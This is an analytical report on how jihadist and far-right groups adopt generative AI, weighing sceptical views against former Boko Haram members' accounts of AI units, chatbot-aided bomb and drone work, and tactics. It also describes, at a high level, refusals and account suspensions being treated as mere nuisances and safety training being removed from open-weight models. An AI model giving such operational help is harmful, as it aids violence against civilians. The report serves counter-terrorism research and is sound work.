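# How extremist organizations adopt generative AI, compared with video, encryption and social media

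## Extremist organizations, their supporters and generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Extremist organizations are groups with members, some leadership and a political or religious programme that they pursue, or want others to pursue, through violence. By 2023, their sympathizers were making propaganda pictures with generative AI, much as earlier sympathizers had passed around video tapes and later opened Twitter accounts.

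Analysts disagree about how much extremists' use of generative AI matters. Some think the uptake is slow and changes little; others think it is organized and that governments underestimate it. They disagree partly about what to count. The term "terrorist use of AI" can cover a teenager making a propaganda picture in his bedroom, a magazine editor in Afghanistan running articles through a translation tool and a man asking a chatbot about explosives, though these cases have very little in common.

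### Hierarchies and networks

Most of the documented cases come from two movements. One is the jihadist movement, made up of the militant Islamist groups al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their affiliates. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual survey, describes jihadists as people who reject democracy and want a state under Islamic law alone, as they interpret it. Osama bin Laden founded al-Qaeda. The Islamic State split from it in 2013, lost the last of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2019, and now consists mostly of regional branches that it calls provinces. Khorasan Province (ISKP) operates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. West Africa Province (ISWAP), a faction of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, carried out more attacks in the first half of 2026 than any other affiliate, according to *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing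 by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the UN Security Council's work. Al-Qaeda's branches include al-Shabaab in Somalia, JNIM in the Sahel and an affiliate in Yemen.

Parts of these organizations' chains of command still work. The Islamic State runs a General Directorate of Provinces, whose head, also the group's deputy leader, died in a joint Nigerian and US operation in May 2026. Money also moves up the chain. FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), a summary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, mentions a $50 million ransom that UN investigators traced from JNIM to al-Qaeda's senior leadership. But the groups are hierarchies only in a loose sense. About two-thirds of both groups' fighters are now in Africa, far from the old centres. In August, the United Nations (2026) reported from the Security Council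 that counter-terrorism operations had reduced the Islamic State's ability to direct operations centrally, and that a shared ideology held its affiliates together. The UN Monitoring Team's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) noted "lingering questions" about whether al-Qaeda's presumed leader really leads it.

The far right, here meaning white-supremacist, neo-Nazi and violent anti-immigrant groups and online networks, has no central leader or administration comparable to a caliph or a directorate. The Council of the EU's *Trends and dynamics in international right-wing extremism and terrorism* (2025) describes the threat in terms of "networks and individuals". The best-known network is The Base, a neo-Nazi paramilitary group whose cells hope that violence will speed up the collapse of society. It is the only right-wing group on the EU's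 terrorist sanctions list. Active Clubs, which are looser still, are local groups that train together in combat sports and share a far-right outlook. Europol warns that some gyms use the name with no connection to extremism. Small hierarchies do exist. One Belgian group that took its ideas from The Base had only a handful of followers and no regional branches, but its leader kept lists ranking the members by what they had done.

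### Official media, supporter media and lone actors

Official media is material issued by an organization's own media offices, such as the Islamic State's weekly Arabic newsletter, al-Naba. Supporter media comes from sympathizers whom the organization does not direct, and there is far more of it. In *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* (2025), Moustafa Ayad, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted 93 unofficial Islamic State outlets and groups. Many were run by small, scattered networks, and together they published in more than 20 languages without the central media office's approval. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, Ayad (2026) counted 94 and thought the true number was well over 100. He also distinguished "influencers", individual supporters with recognizable online personas who share both official and unofficial material.

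Official and unofficial media mix constantly. One unofficial outlet that Ayad followed copied official Islamic State news releases, put its own news brand on them and sent them to a Telegram channel with more than 286,000 subscribers.

Some outlets are hard to classify as official or merely friendly. Al-Azaim publishes *Voice of Khorasan*, ISKP's magazine, and Europol lists it as a "pro-IS" outlet with close ties to the branch. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of the Islamic State's use of technology, count the main propaganda arm of each province as official even where the central leadership has never formally acknowledged it. The classification matters because the magazine urged its readers to use AI in June 2025, so whether any part of the Islamic State has recommended the technology to its followers depends on whether Al-Azaim is official. Broekaert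 and Clarke's reading seems better, since ISKP has let Al-Azaim publish its flagship magazine for years and has in practice made the outlet its own.

A lone actor is someone who plans violence for a cause without direction from an organization. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including all nine jihadist attacks. Several of these attackers had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State, but Europol found little evidence that it had instructed them, and the group did not claim their attacks. The group seems content for supporters to act without its direction. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, an al-Naba editorial mocked Western governments for looking for an organization behind it.

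Someone who attacks alone but under an organization's direction is not a lone actor in this sense. Mohammed Daleel was alone when he set off a bomb near a music festival in Germany in July 2016. But according to *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020), he had been exchanging messages with an Islamic State handler, who talked him out of his doubts moments before. That made him a directed attacker, even though his handler was far away. A person who plots with a chatbot's advice remains a lone actor, because no extremist organization is behind the chatbot.

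### What generative AI does, and who can watch

*Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele's handbook chapter on extremist uses of the technology, defines generative AI as models that learn patterns in text, images, sound or video in order to create similar content. A developer trains the model on a huge collection of examples, and a user then types a request, called a prompt, for new material. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Related models clone voices, translate speech and draw pictures.

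Plenty of automation is not generative, and mixing the two inflates the count of generative AI use. The Islamic State has long used Telegram bots to distribute its material and draw people in, but many of them only follow fixed rules. These bots pick from a few prepared answers, while a chatbot built on a language model composes a reply to whatever the user has just written.

How easily misuse can be stopped or measured depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives every request and can refuse it, record it, close the account or call the police. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training, for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, including the refusals that the developer trained into it, without the developer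 seeing what they do. Users of the message board 4chan did something like this in 2023, when they turned a language model from Meta into an antisemitic chatbot.

The distinction between hosted and locally run models depends less on where a model runs than on who controls it. Broekaert and Clarke point out that an intermediary can also host an open-weight model on the internet, outside the developer's control. They add that the models people run at home are often much weaker than the best hosted ones, but that many of the tasks that interest extremists do not need the best models. On Islamic State's own chat server, one supporter recommended locally run models, saying that they do not pass questions to companies that might report the user.

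The public record of extremists' use of generative AI leans towards hosted models. When Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathizer in Vienna in April 2025, investigators found his ChatGPT logs. Someone who runs a model at home and wipes the disk leaves much less evidence, so counts of known cases will tend to be too low, by an unknown amount.

### Adoption in four phases

Adoption means repeated use of a technology as part of a group's normal work, and it usually starts with a single trial. Broekaert and Clarke describe the path in four phases, which Clarke had set out with Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Matt Shear in 2020. In the first phase, the group experiments and does badly. In the second, iteration, the group benefits as companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and its own methods get better, with setbacks. In the third, breakthrough, its success rate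 rises sharply. In the fourth, competition, companies and governments develop countermeasures and both sides keep adjusting. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues leave the outcome of this phase open.

Extremists' use of drones illustrates the whole sequence. In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a remote-controlled helicopter in its chemical weapons programme, but the helicopter crashed. Over the next two decades, manufacturers made small drones cheap and easy to fly for hobbyists and film-makers. The Islamic State was filming from the air by mid-2014, and in October 2016 one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters who had shot it down. By 2018 there were 155 manufacturers of counter-drone systems, but Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues still thought the militants had the advantage.

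Broekaert and Clarke conclude that an early failure should not reassure anyone, because it may be the first phase of adoption. That is right, but they based their adoption curve on social media and drones, two technologies that extremists went on to master. A tool that a group tries once and drops also begins with a failure, and during the first phase the two cases look the same. Broekaert and Clarke themselves say that earlier threat assessments got augmented and virtual reality wrong by ignoring how the Islamic State actually takes up technology. Groups can also lose capabilities they have developed. The Islamic State built increasingly deadly vehicle bombs in the mid-2010s, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of the engineers were dead.

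Whether a group gets past its first experiments depends partly on affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is what a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designers intended it. Facebook built its "professional mode" for people who make content for a living, and the mode gives them detailed figures on their audience. Ayad found 105 Islamic State support accounts that appeared to use it, which Meta had not intended. The mode gave them the same figures and possibly, in some countries, a share of the advertising money, though he could not confirm that anyone had been paid.

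Because affordance depends on the user, the same program can be very useful to one group and of little use to another. Automatic translation should matter more to a movement that issues its statements in Arabic and wants readers in Bangladesh than to a neo-Nazi chat group whose members all speak English. A group's beliefs also matter. An AI newsreader is a convenience for a far-right video channel, but some Islamic State supporters blurred the face of theirs, apparently because of the religious prohibition on images of living beings.

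### Efficiency, capability and effect

Suppose a small supporter outlet uses AI to translate al-Naba into Bengali. If it already had a translator, who now finishes in an hour instead of a day, the gain is in efficiency. If nobody in the outlet knows Bengali, the gain is in capability, because the outlet could not have produced the translation before. Whether anyone in Dhaka then reads the newsletter, is moved by it and joins is a question of effect, which covers recruits, fear and successful attacks.

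Efficiency and capability are easy to confuse, and whether a tool adds a capability depends on who uses it. A translation tool that transforms a three-person outlet may add nothing new to the Islamic State as a whole, which could publish in many languages ten years ago because it had members and affiliates who spoke them. Large enough efficiency gains can also create new capabilities. Baele expects the larger change to come from these gains, because time, money and skilled staff have always limited extremist propaganda.

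There is little evidence on whether AI has made extremist organizations more effective. Broekaert and Clarke find that the Islamic State's use of AI so far follows an "efficiency logic", and they see little sign that it has enlarged the audience or brought in more recruits, though they note that a handful of extra recruits can be enough to get people killed. Official reports tend to describe how AI is used without assessing its effect. The UN Secretary-General's report of July 2026, as summarized by Security Council Report, calls AI a recurring feature of terrorist activity and says that investigators have found suspects using it to select targets and evade the police. This is good evidence of use, but it does not show whether AI made those plots more effective.

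### A bulletin that nobody repeats

A sympathizer might use AI to make one news bulletin about an attack, with a synthetic presenter, and post it in a chat group. If the organization did not commission the bulletin and nobody makes another, has the organization adopted generative AI?

The organization has not adopted generative AI, since its media offices had no part in the supporter's bulletin and it may not even know the bulletin exists. Supporter media has not adopted the technology either, because adoption requires repeated use and there was none. The maker is not a lone actor, since he planned no violence. He alone gained a small capability, a newsreader he could never have hired. The bulletin's effect is whatever its viewers did next, which was probably nothing. Only later events could show whether it was the first phase of anything.

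If other sympathizers copy one supporter's use of generative AI and keep at it, supporter media has adopted the technology but the organization has not. Something close to this happened in 2024, when one supporter's AI-generated video bulletin about the attack on a Moscow concert hall set off an argument over whether such videos were permissible, and more bulletins followed. Broekaert and Clarke think the Islamic State usually adopts tools in this order, with supporters trying them first and official propaganda endorsing them later. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague also describes the youth material that circulates in the group's name as largely bottom-up. The organization itself adopts the technology only when its own media offices use it routinely, which outsiders may struggle to confirm. Broekaert and Clarke suspect that official outlets already use generative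 AI for pictures and translation, but they are relying on detection software and the look of the images, and they say they cannot be certain.

This also explains how Baele can call extremist use of generative AI "sporadic and disjointed" while the UN calls it recurring. Baele is looking for a group that has made the technology part of its strategy, whereas the UN is reporting what turns up in investigations. Many unconnected individuals using the technology would produce recurring cases without anything close to a group strategy.

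On the far right, it is often impossible to say whether an organization itself has adopted generative AI. The Active Clubs, for example, have no central leader who could commission a bulletin or disown one. An analyst can still find out how many of the local groups use the tools, and how often.

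## The case that generative AI changes little

Sceptics accept that extremists use generative AI and will use it more. They doubt that it lets extremists do much that they could not do before. In its strict form, their argument has four steps:

1. Terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use.
2. They take up new means of communication early, but they are conservative about how they attack.
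3. Generative AI is very easy for them to get and moderately useful to them, but nobody has shown that it has had much effect.
4. So AI will speed up some of their work without changing the threat much, and governments that prepare for something worse will waste money and attention.

None of these steps is silly, and the first two have a long record behind them.

### What terrorists choose

In the 1970s the Provisional IRA needed reliable timers for its bombs. It used a cheap Swiss device, already on sale to remind motorists when their parking was about to run out, rather than inventing its own.

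Groups that live in hiding have good reasons to keep using familiar methods. A new kind of bomb that fails to go off wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Testing it beforehand is also risky. The old methods still kill people. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Even the September 11 attacks combined two methods that terrorists already knew, hijacking and suicide attacks.

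Terrorists have been quicker to adopt new communication technology than new weapons. They made early use of newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first, because an attack frightens only the people who hear about it. Mistakes in propaganda are also less dangerous, since a group can delete a bad video and make another, while a badly made bomb may kill the person building it. If the sceptics are right, extremist groups should adopt generative AI early for propaganda and late, if at all, for attacks.

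### Nineteen criteria

Sceptics judge generative AI against two lists of what terrorists look for in a tool. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman drew up the first in 2007 to explain why some attack methods appeal more than others. The initials of its nine criteria spell MURDEROUS. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin later proposed ten criteria for the technologies most useful to violent non-state groups. Broekaert and Colin Clarke describe an attacker whose equipment fits Cronin's list well. The man who drove a truck into a New Year crowd in New Orleans in 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses and used peer-to-peer rental services, both available to any customer.

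The lists overlap so much that the sceptics sort all nineteen criteria under three headings. Capability covers what a tool can do and what its user believes it can do. Availability covers how easily the user can use it. Effect covers its physical and psychological consequences.

| | Clarke and Newman | Cronin | Generative AI, as sceptics see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | multi-purpose, removable, reliable | multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customizable | moderate |
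| Availability | undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available | high |
| Effect | destructive, enjoyable | effective | little proven |

The high rating for availability is mostly fair, since many AI tools are free and can be used without training. But in 2025 only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet, and both countries face severe terrorist violence. Rating the tools "undetectable" and "safe" is also generous, at least for hosted models, and sceptics mention surveillance as a reason extremists may hold back from using them.

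Sceptics grant that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce, and that it can help someone research a target by compiling public information. But terrorists have been able to study buildings from a laptop for years, and drones let them look more closely. So far, sceptics see no way for a chatbot's answers to lead to a new method of attack. For chemical or biological weapons in particular, a group would still need tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and cannot be fully written down.

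Chatbots can also create what design theorists call a false affordance, where a tool seems to offer something it does not, as when a chatbot confidently gives wrong instructions. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, thought the chatbots of the time were so unreliable that relying on them for information was as likely to hinder terrorists as to help them. That argument is weaker now. CSIS notes that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow scientific tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, so the case that AI changes little should not depend on the models being unreliable.

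Sceptics are most confident on the question of effect, and doubt that more extremist content would recruit many more people. Communication researchers long ago gave up the idea that a message acts directly on its audience, like an injection. People ignore most of what they see and filter the rest through what they already believe and what their friends think. Attention is also scarce, as the economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971, and extremists have to compete for it with advertisers, governments and teenagers who can now produce endless material too.

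Cronin's list describes cheap, simple, customizable, commercially available tools with many uses, which closely matches ChatGPT. Taken at face value, the list suggests that terrorists will adopt generative AI enthusiastically. The claim that little will change rests almost entirely on the three criteria, out of nineteen, in the bottom row of the table. The sceptics' main evidence on those three is that nobody has yet found an effect. No one has tested either list against data.

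### Trials that nobody repeated

Wells (2025), a security consultant who used to run research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, found in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that extremists who tried AI mostly had not kept using it, which suggests that it was not very useful to them. The AI newsreaders that announced ISKP attacks in spring 2024 attracted a lot of notice, but they did not become a standard way of making bulletins, and extremists went on producing most of their material with older tools. Wells saw little evidence of a surge in extremist content or of new audiences. He also examined three violent incidents from the first half of 2025 in which the attackers had reportedly used AI. It did not appear to have supplied anything that would have been hard to get elsewhere, and it was unclear whether at least two of the three incidents were terrorism.

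Organized criminals, meanwhile, had moved much faster. Fraudsters used fake voices and faces to cheat people and companies. Criminals produced child abuse images in bulk, and underground sellers offered language models without safeguards and AI-made identity documents. People with modest skills used AI to carry out cyberattacks that had once required experts.

Wells finds most of the obvious explanations for the gap weak. Extremists are unlikely to lack the skill or money for tools that are free and easy to use. Platforms are unlikely to be catching AI-made propaganda when so much ordinary propaganda gets through. Old, hierarchical leadership might explain al-Qaeda's slowness, but crime groups with similar leadership have adopted AI. The remaining explanations are that extremists may believe AI is impermissible, a scruple few criminals share, or that they tried it and gained little. In the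 countries with the most terrorism, armed groups may be content with their existing methods.

Thomas Hegghammer, who studies jihadism, gives a similar explanation in an unpublished 2026 paper. Jihadists do not appear to be using generative AI, he says, because they have no operational need for it. This is wrong about jihadists as a whole, since supporters plainly do use it, but it is quite plausible as an explanation of why an organization might not bother. In Byman, Bacon and Juelich's *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a podcast discussion, Tricia Bacon of American University contrasts al-Shabaab with ISKP. Al-Shabaab already has an experienced propaganda operation in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English, and Bacon doubts that it needed AI to improve something that was working. ISKP wants to reach readers in languages it does not yet cover, so it uses AI more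 often.

Wells's comparison with crime is less damning than it looks, though. Generative AI suits fraud unusually well because a fraudster deceives strangers by text and voice, can approach thousands at once, and knows within days whether he has made money. Few of an extremist organization's tasks are like that, apart from fundraising scams, which CSIS expects AI to improve. Fraud also leaves victims who complain to the police, whereas a commander asking a chatbot for advice does not. Some of the gap between criminals and extremists is probably real, but some of it exists because outsiders hear less about how extremists use AI.

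Wells himself expects the number of known cases to rise. Extremists took up cryptocurrency slowly in part because few people used it, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, many of them young. He warns that if AI appears in more terrorism trials, this need not mean that terrorists have become more inventive, since a defendant who asks a chatbot about everything else will also ask it about his plot.

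### A milder version

CSIS agrees with much of this. Byman and Subrahmanian quote the criticism in the strict argument that worst-case speculation drives much of the discussion of AI and terrorism. They call the likely result "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and expect most propaganda to keep failing, however cheaply AI produces it.

On the strict view, AI mostly lets terrorists do the same things faster. Byman and Subrahmanian think the cumulative changes matter more than that. They think AI will also let people with little training do things that used to take an expert, so small groups can do work that once needed large ones. They expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent and think this could lead to more deaths, especially where lone actors are already a serious problem or a capable group is attacking often.

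Researchers also disagree about chatbots that radicalize people. The strict sceptics call them conceivable but point out that nobody has shown how to automate something as messy and social as radicalization. Byman and Subrahmanian think the effect on radicalization may be the most socially significant of all, because people already confide in chatbots and an extremist one could act as recruiter and mentor in a single conversation. This is a forecast, and they offer no case of an organization successfully radicalizing people this way.

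Bacon roughly estimates that generative AI improves some activities of some organizations by 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%, and sees nothing like a group going from no capability to a nuclear weapon. These figures are impressions from a conversation, not measurements, and she applies them only to mature organizations that already had their own ways of working. A group that forms now and builds its routines around AI from the start might develop faster, but she thinks it is too early to tell.

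### Objections

Critics of the sceptical case argue that analysts study what extremists post online because that is what analysts can see. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University argues that propaganda gets more than its share of attention for this reason, while other uses stay out of researchers' sight. Byman adds that many experts in the field built their reputations studying social media, which would never have revealed a 10% improvement in a bomb. Tyler Houser and Beidi Dong's review of research on AI and terrorism supports this criticism. Of the 28 studies that met their criteria, only one dealt with what terrorists gain from easier access to information, and only in passing.

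Sceptics can reply that evidence from court cases and police investigations does not depend on propaganda, and that the cases of this kind Wells examined showed little gain from generative AI. This is a decent answer for Europe and North America, where the police seize phones and read chat logs, but a poor one for an insurgent camp in the Lake Chad basin.

The sceptics' arguments also predate some of the evidence against them. Wells was writing in September 2025, and the strict argument dates from May 2026. In July 2026 Juelich published interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who described outside trainers and specialist AI units. Their accounts weaken the claim that organizations have barely taken up the technology. They also go against Wells's 2024 prediction that individual supporters would drive adoption, rather than structured organizations investing from the top. Most of the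 AI use they described dates from 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so it was already under way while the sceptics were reporting slow uptake.

But the interviews do little to weaken the point about effect. As HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) makes clear, Juelich neither measured how much AI had improved the group's capabilities nor claimed that it had enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Bacon gave her estimate of 5% to 20% in September, with Juelich present and after the study had come out.

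Small gains can add up, however. Broekaert and Clarke point out that jihadists came to the internet gradually, starting with static websites, and that much of their recruitment now depends on it. Juelich thinks small improvements can also accumulate until a group solves a problem that had defeated it. She also objects to how people use the word "new". Armed drones were already used in warfare when ISWAP acquired them, but they were new to ISWAP.

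The sceptical case is strong for propaganda, because each additional video competes with everything else on the viewer's phone, and the tenth translation is worth less than the first. It is much weaker for attacks, which do not compete for attention in that way. If AI helps a group repair captured weapons or lose fewer fighters, those gains do not cancel one another out, and the group keeps them for its next attack. Outsiders also have the least information about attacks.

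Strict sceptics accept that there is a small chance of a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack. But they argue that money and officials' time spent on hypothetical AI attacks are not available for other kinds of counter-terrorism, or for countering cyberattacks by hostile states and criminals, which they consider both likelier and more damaging. They also worry about what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a fear comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Exaggerated fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

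CSIS draws the opposite lesson, that a small probability of catastrophe justifies "sustained vigilance". Byman and Subrahmanian expect the need for laboratories, materials and tacit knowledge to remain a serious obstacle to such an attack, and they think most terrorist groups would not want to unleash a disease on their own supporters. They worry more about cults and nihilists who have no supporters to protect.

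CSIS has the stronger argument on this last point. The sceptics are right that panic is expensive, but Byman and Subrahmanian ask for rigorous testing of what AI models can contribute to chemical and biological weapons, and for independent audits of the companies' safeguards. Both would cost very little compared with a counter-terrorism budget or a war.

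## The case that organized adoption is already advanced

Those who argue that organized adoption is already advanced object that analysts judge AI use by what extremists post online. Organizations publish their propaganda but hide most of their other work. An analyst who follows Telegram channels will see AI-made posters and newsreaders, but not a commander asking a chatbot how to repair a captured truck.

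Until 2026, most of the evidence on West African groups came from their visible activity online. Researchers pieced together Boko Haram's use of AI from forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Some time after April 2025, an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, called AI use by African terrorist groups "emerging, with little sophistication". If former members of Boko Haram are telling the truth, foreign trainers had by then been coaching its commanders for about two years.

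Antonia Juelich also argued, in her discussion with Byman and colleagues, that organizations have reasons for secrecy that their supporters lack. Jihadist sympathizers debated openly whether AI was un-Islamic, partly because developers had trained it on Western voices and faces, and analysts took the debate as a sign that adoption would be slow. But a commander who wants his weapons to work has no need to take part in an online debate. Juelich also thinks many people misunderstand AI as an extension of social media, which would lead them to look for extremists' use of AI in the same places they looked for their use of social media.

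This reasoning can also support false claims, since anyone can attribute a lack of evidence to secrecy. On its own, it justifies only uncertainty about what happens inside the groups. Learning more requires asking people who were in them.

### Twenty-seven former members

Juelich's study of north-east Nigeria, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, from both ISWAP and its rival faction, JAS. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it on 10 July 2026. The title quotes a former commander. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

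Juelich told France 24 that she found former members willing to talk only because she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and that it still took a lot of trust building. According to ADF Magazine, her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They are well placed to describe how the group used AI, because it kept the tools from its lower ranks, but they are less useful for judging how much difference AI made to ordinary fighters.

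Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The best source is Juelich, who conducted the interviews and dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Lawfare, 2 December 2026). Small Wars Journal seems to have mistaken the years her questions covered for the years of the interviews.

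Accounts also differ on which years the interviews cover. Juelich told Byman that they cover 2023 to early or mid-2025, and *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) also reports use as late as mid-2025. But eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which carries an AFP interview with Juelich, says that the study covers 2023 and 2024 and that only one former member could speak about 2025. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved in 2024. These accounts are consistent if nearly all the interviewees had left the group by the end of 2024 and one stayed longer. The study is therefore good evidence about 2024 but offers little about 2025.

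### Trainers, units and ranks

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State, whom they called "the white guys", repeatedly visited the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach commanders how to use AI. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers used a projector, and one former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at a workshop of this kind. The trainers also provided laptops, set up accounts and continued to help online after they left.

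JAS learned from different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks AI skills are spreading between armed groups through the same channels that knowledge of weapons and drones did earlier.

Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line, each with five to 20 people. They questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed paid accounts with several companies, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The units apparently wrote most of their questions in English and Arabic.

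In Boko Haram, only members of the units and commanders of middle rank and above could use the tools. A fighter with a question passed it up, someone with access asked a chatbot, and the answer came back down. The group restricts access because it holds many of its fighters by coercion and does not trust them with phones or the internet either.

If these accounts are right, the organization itself adopted AI, rather than its admirers. It had people, equipment, money and rules to support the work, which would therefore survive the death or desertion of any one member. Broekaert and Clarke would have expected supporters to adopt AI first, but in Nigeria experienced outsiders went straight to the commanders. Broekaert and Clarke are right to object to treating all extremists as "swift and skilled adopters", but trainers could let even a slow, unskilled group skip much of the clumsy experimenting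 with which adoption normally begins.

In Juelich's study, former members described people typing questions into AI tools and taking the answers to a commander, who then decided. Some accounts make this sound more futuristic than it is. Small Wars Journal, for example, concludes from the study and a related article on plots that terrorists are "automating operational planning" and decision-making.

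### What they asked

The most ordinary use was maintaining equipment. Boko Haram seizes much of its weaponry from soldiers and military bases, and fighters often did not know how to use or repair what they had taken. They used to ask contacts in the wider network and wait for a reply, or for a trainer to visit. Now they bring the item back to camp and a commander asks a chatbot about it. They probably get much the same information as before, but sooner.

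This weakens Hegghammer's claim that jihadists have no operational need for AI. A group that waits weeks for someone abroad to explain a captured weapon has a mundane operational need for faster help.

Commanders also asked the chatbots for tactical advice before and during attacks, and used them afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into an attack because it had that many, and lost 60. With the help of AI, he said, it learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Others said the chatbots helped with logistics and with keeping operations secret.

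Former members also said that chatbots had helped them make more powerful bombs. ISWAP had long tried to arm drones, with help from the internet and from foreigners, and interviewees said that specific answers from AI finally made it work. Juelich told AFP that the new element was the ability to ask a specific question and get step-by-step instructions.

Like other users, the group found that chatbots invented things, and one interviewee concluded that "sometimes we still have to supplement with our brain". Some men died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, though Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the men had carried them out badly. Chatbots refused some requests and companies suspended some accounts, but former members considered this more a nuisance than a barrier. They thought the group's main limitation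 was a shortage of people who were good at using AI.

Some interviewees said that Boko Haram had considered weapons of mass destruction. Its leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach, and disagreed more about releasing such a weapon than about acquiring one. This partly supports Byman and Subrahmanian's view that most terrorist groups would not want to spread disease among their own supporters. It is not very reassuring, because a group can want a weapon for leverage. Boko Haram's actual use of AI remained conventional.

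### The trenches

The Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases and around towns, and the trenches stopped ISWAP's motorcycles. Members of the faction had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges. They asked AI how to make such jumps, then practised them.

Eighteen fighters died in the training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. One former member said that in the next attack "we could jump".

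More than two men died for every one who succeeded. A chatbot can describe a jump, but a rider still has to practice it, and these riders learned by falling into trenches. One commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the riders went through trial and error anyway. An insurgent group with many fighters and little regard for their lives could absorb these losses, while a cell of five people in a European city could not. How much a group gains from mediocre advice therefore depends partly on how many people it is willing to lose.

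The AI's contribution is hard to judge. The idea came from a film, and without a chatbot ISWAP would still have had the motorcycles, the trenches and men who were willing to try the jump or could be forced to. The advice may have saved some riders or killed some. But sceptics cannot dismiss the episode, because Juelich reports that the trenches had been an obstacle and then stopped being one. Better safeguards might not have prevented it, since, as Juelich says, a question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch is not necessarily sinister.

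### How far the interviews can be trusted

Defectors are imperfect witnesses. They were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and some may have wanted to seem important, please the interviewer or blame AI for things they had done. Those outside the AI units may have been repeating what others told them.

Still, it seems unlikely that they made most of it up. The two factions are rivals with separate trainers, yet members of both described specialist units. The details are mostly bureaucratic (subscriptions, ranks, who may ask what), and people embellishing war stories don't usually invent details like these. Some are also embarrassing, and someone inventing a story of technical skill would probably have left out the deaths of the eighteen riders. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to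 uncover.

An outside check is possible in principle, because the units used accounts with AI companies, which may still have records of what the units asked. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the information, with no safe way to combine it. She said of Juelich's interviews that "sitting alone, it's not perfect".

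The bigger weakness is that Juelich did not measure uplift, meaning what the group could do with AI that it could not have done with a web search and existing manuals, so her study cannot show what Boko Haram would have done anyway. A group that has just lost 60 of 200 men has reason to try smaller units whether or not a chatbot suggests it. ISWAP was getting foreign trainers, equipment and drone expertise in the same years, so even a clear improvement in its attacks would have several possible causes. Juelich acknowledged this to Byman, saying that there are many confounding variables when groups become more powerful and that some gains, such as fewer casualties in their own ranks, are very hard for outsiders to quantify.

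In one passage of her report, as ASIS International quotes it, she seems to go further than that, writing that several improvements together enabled complex operations that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". Interviews cannot show this, though it may be true. They can show that the people involved thought AI helped, which is some evidence that it did, since they had every reason to notice when it did not.

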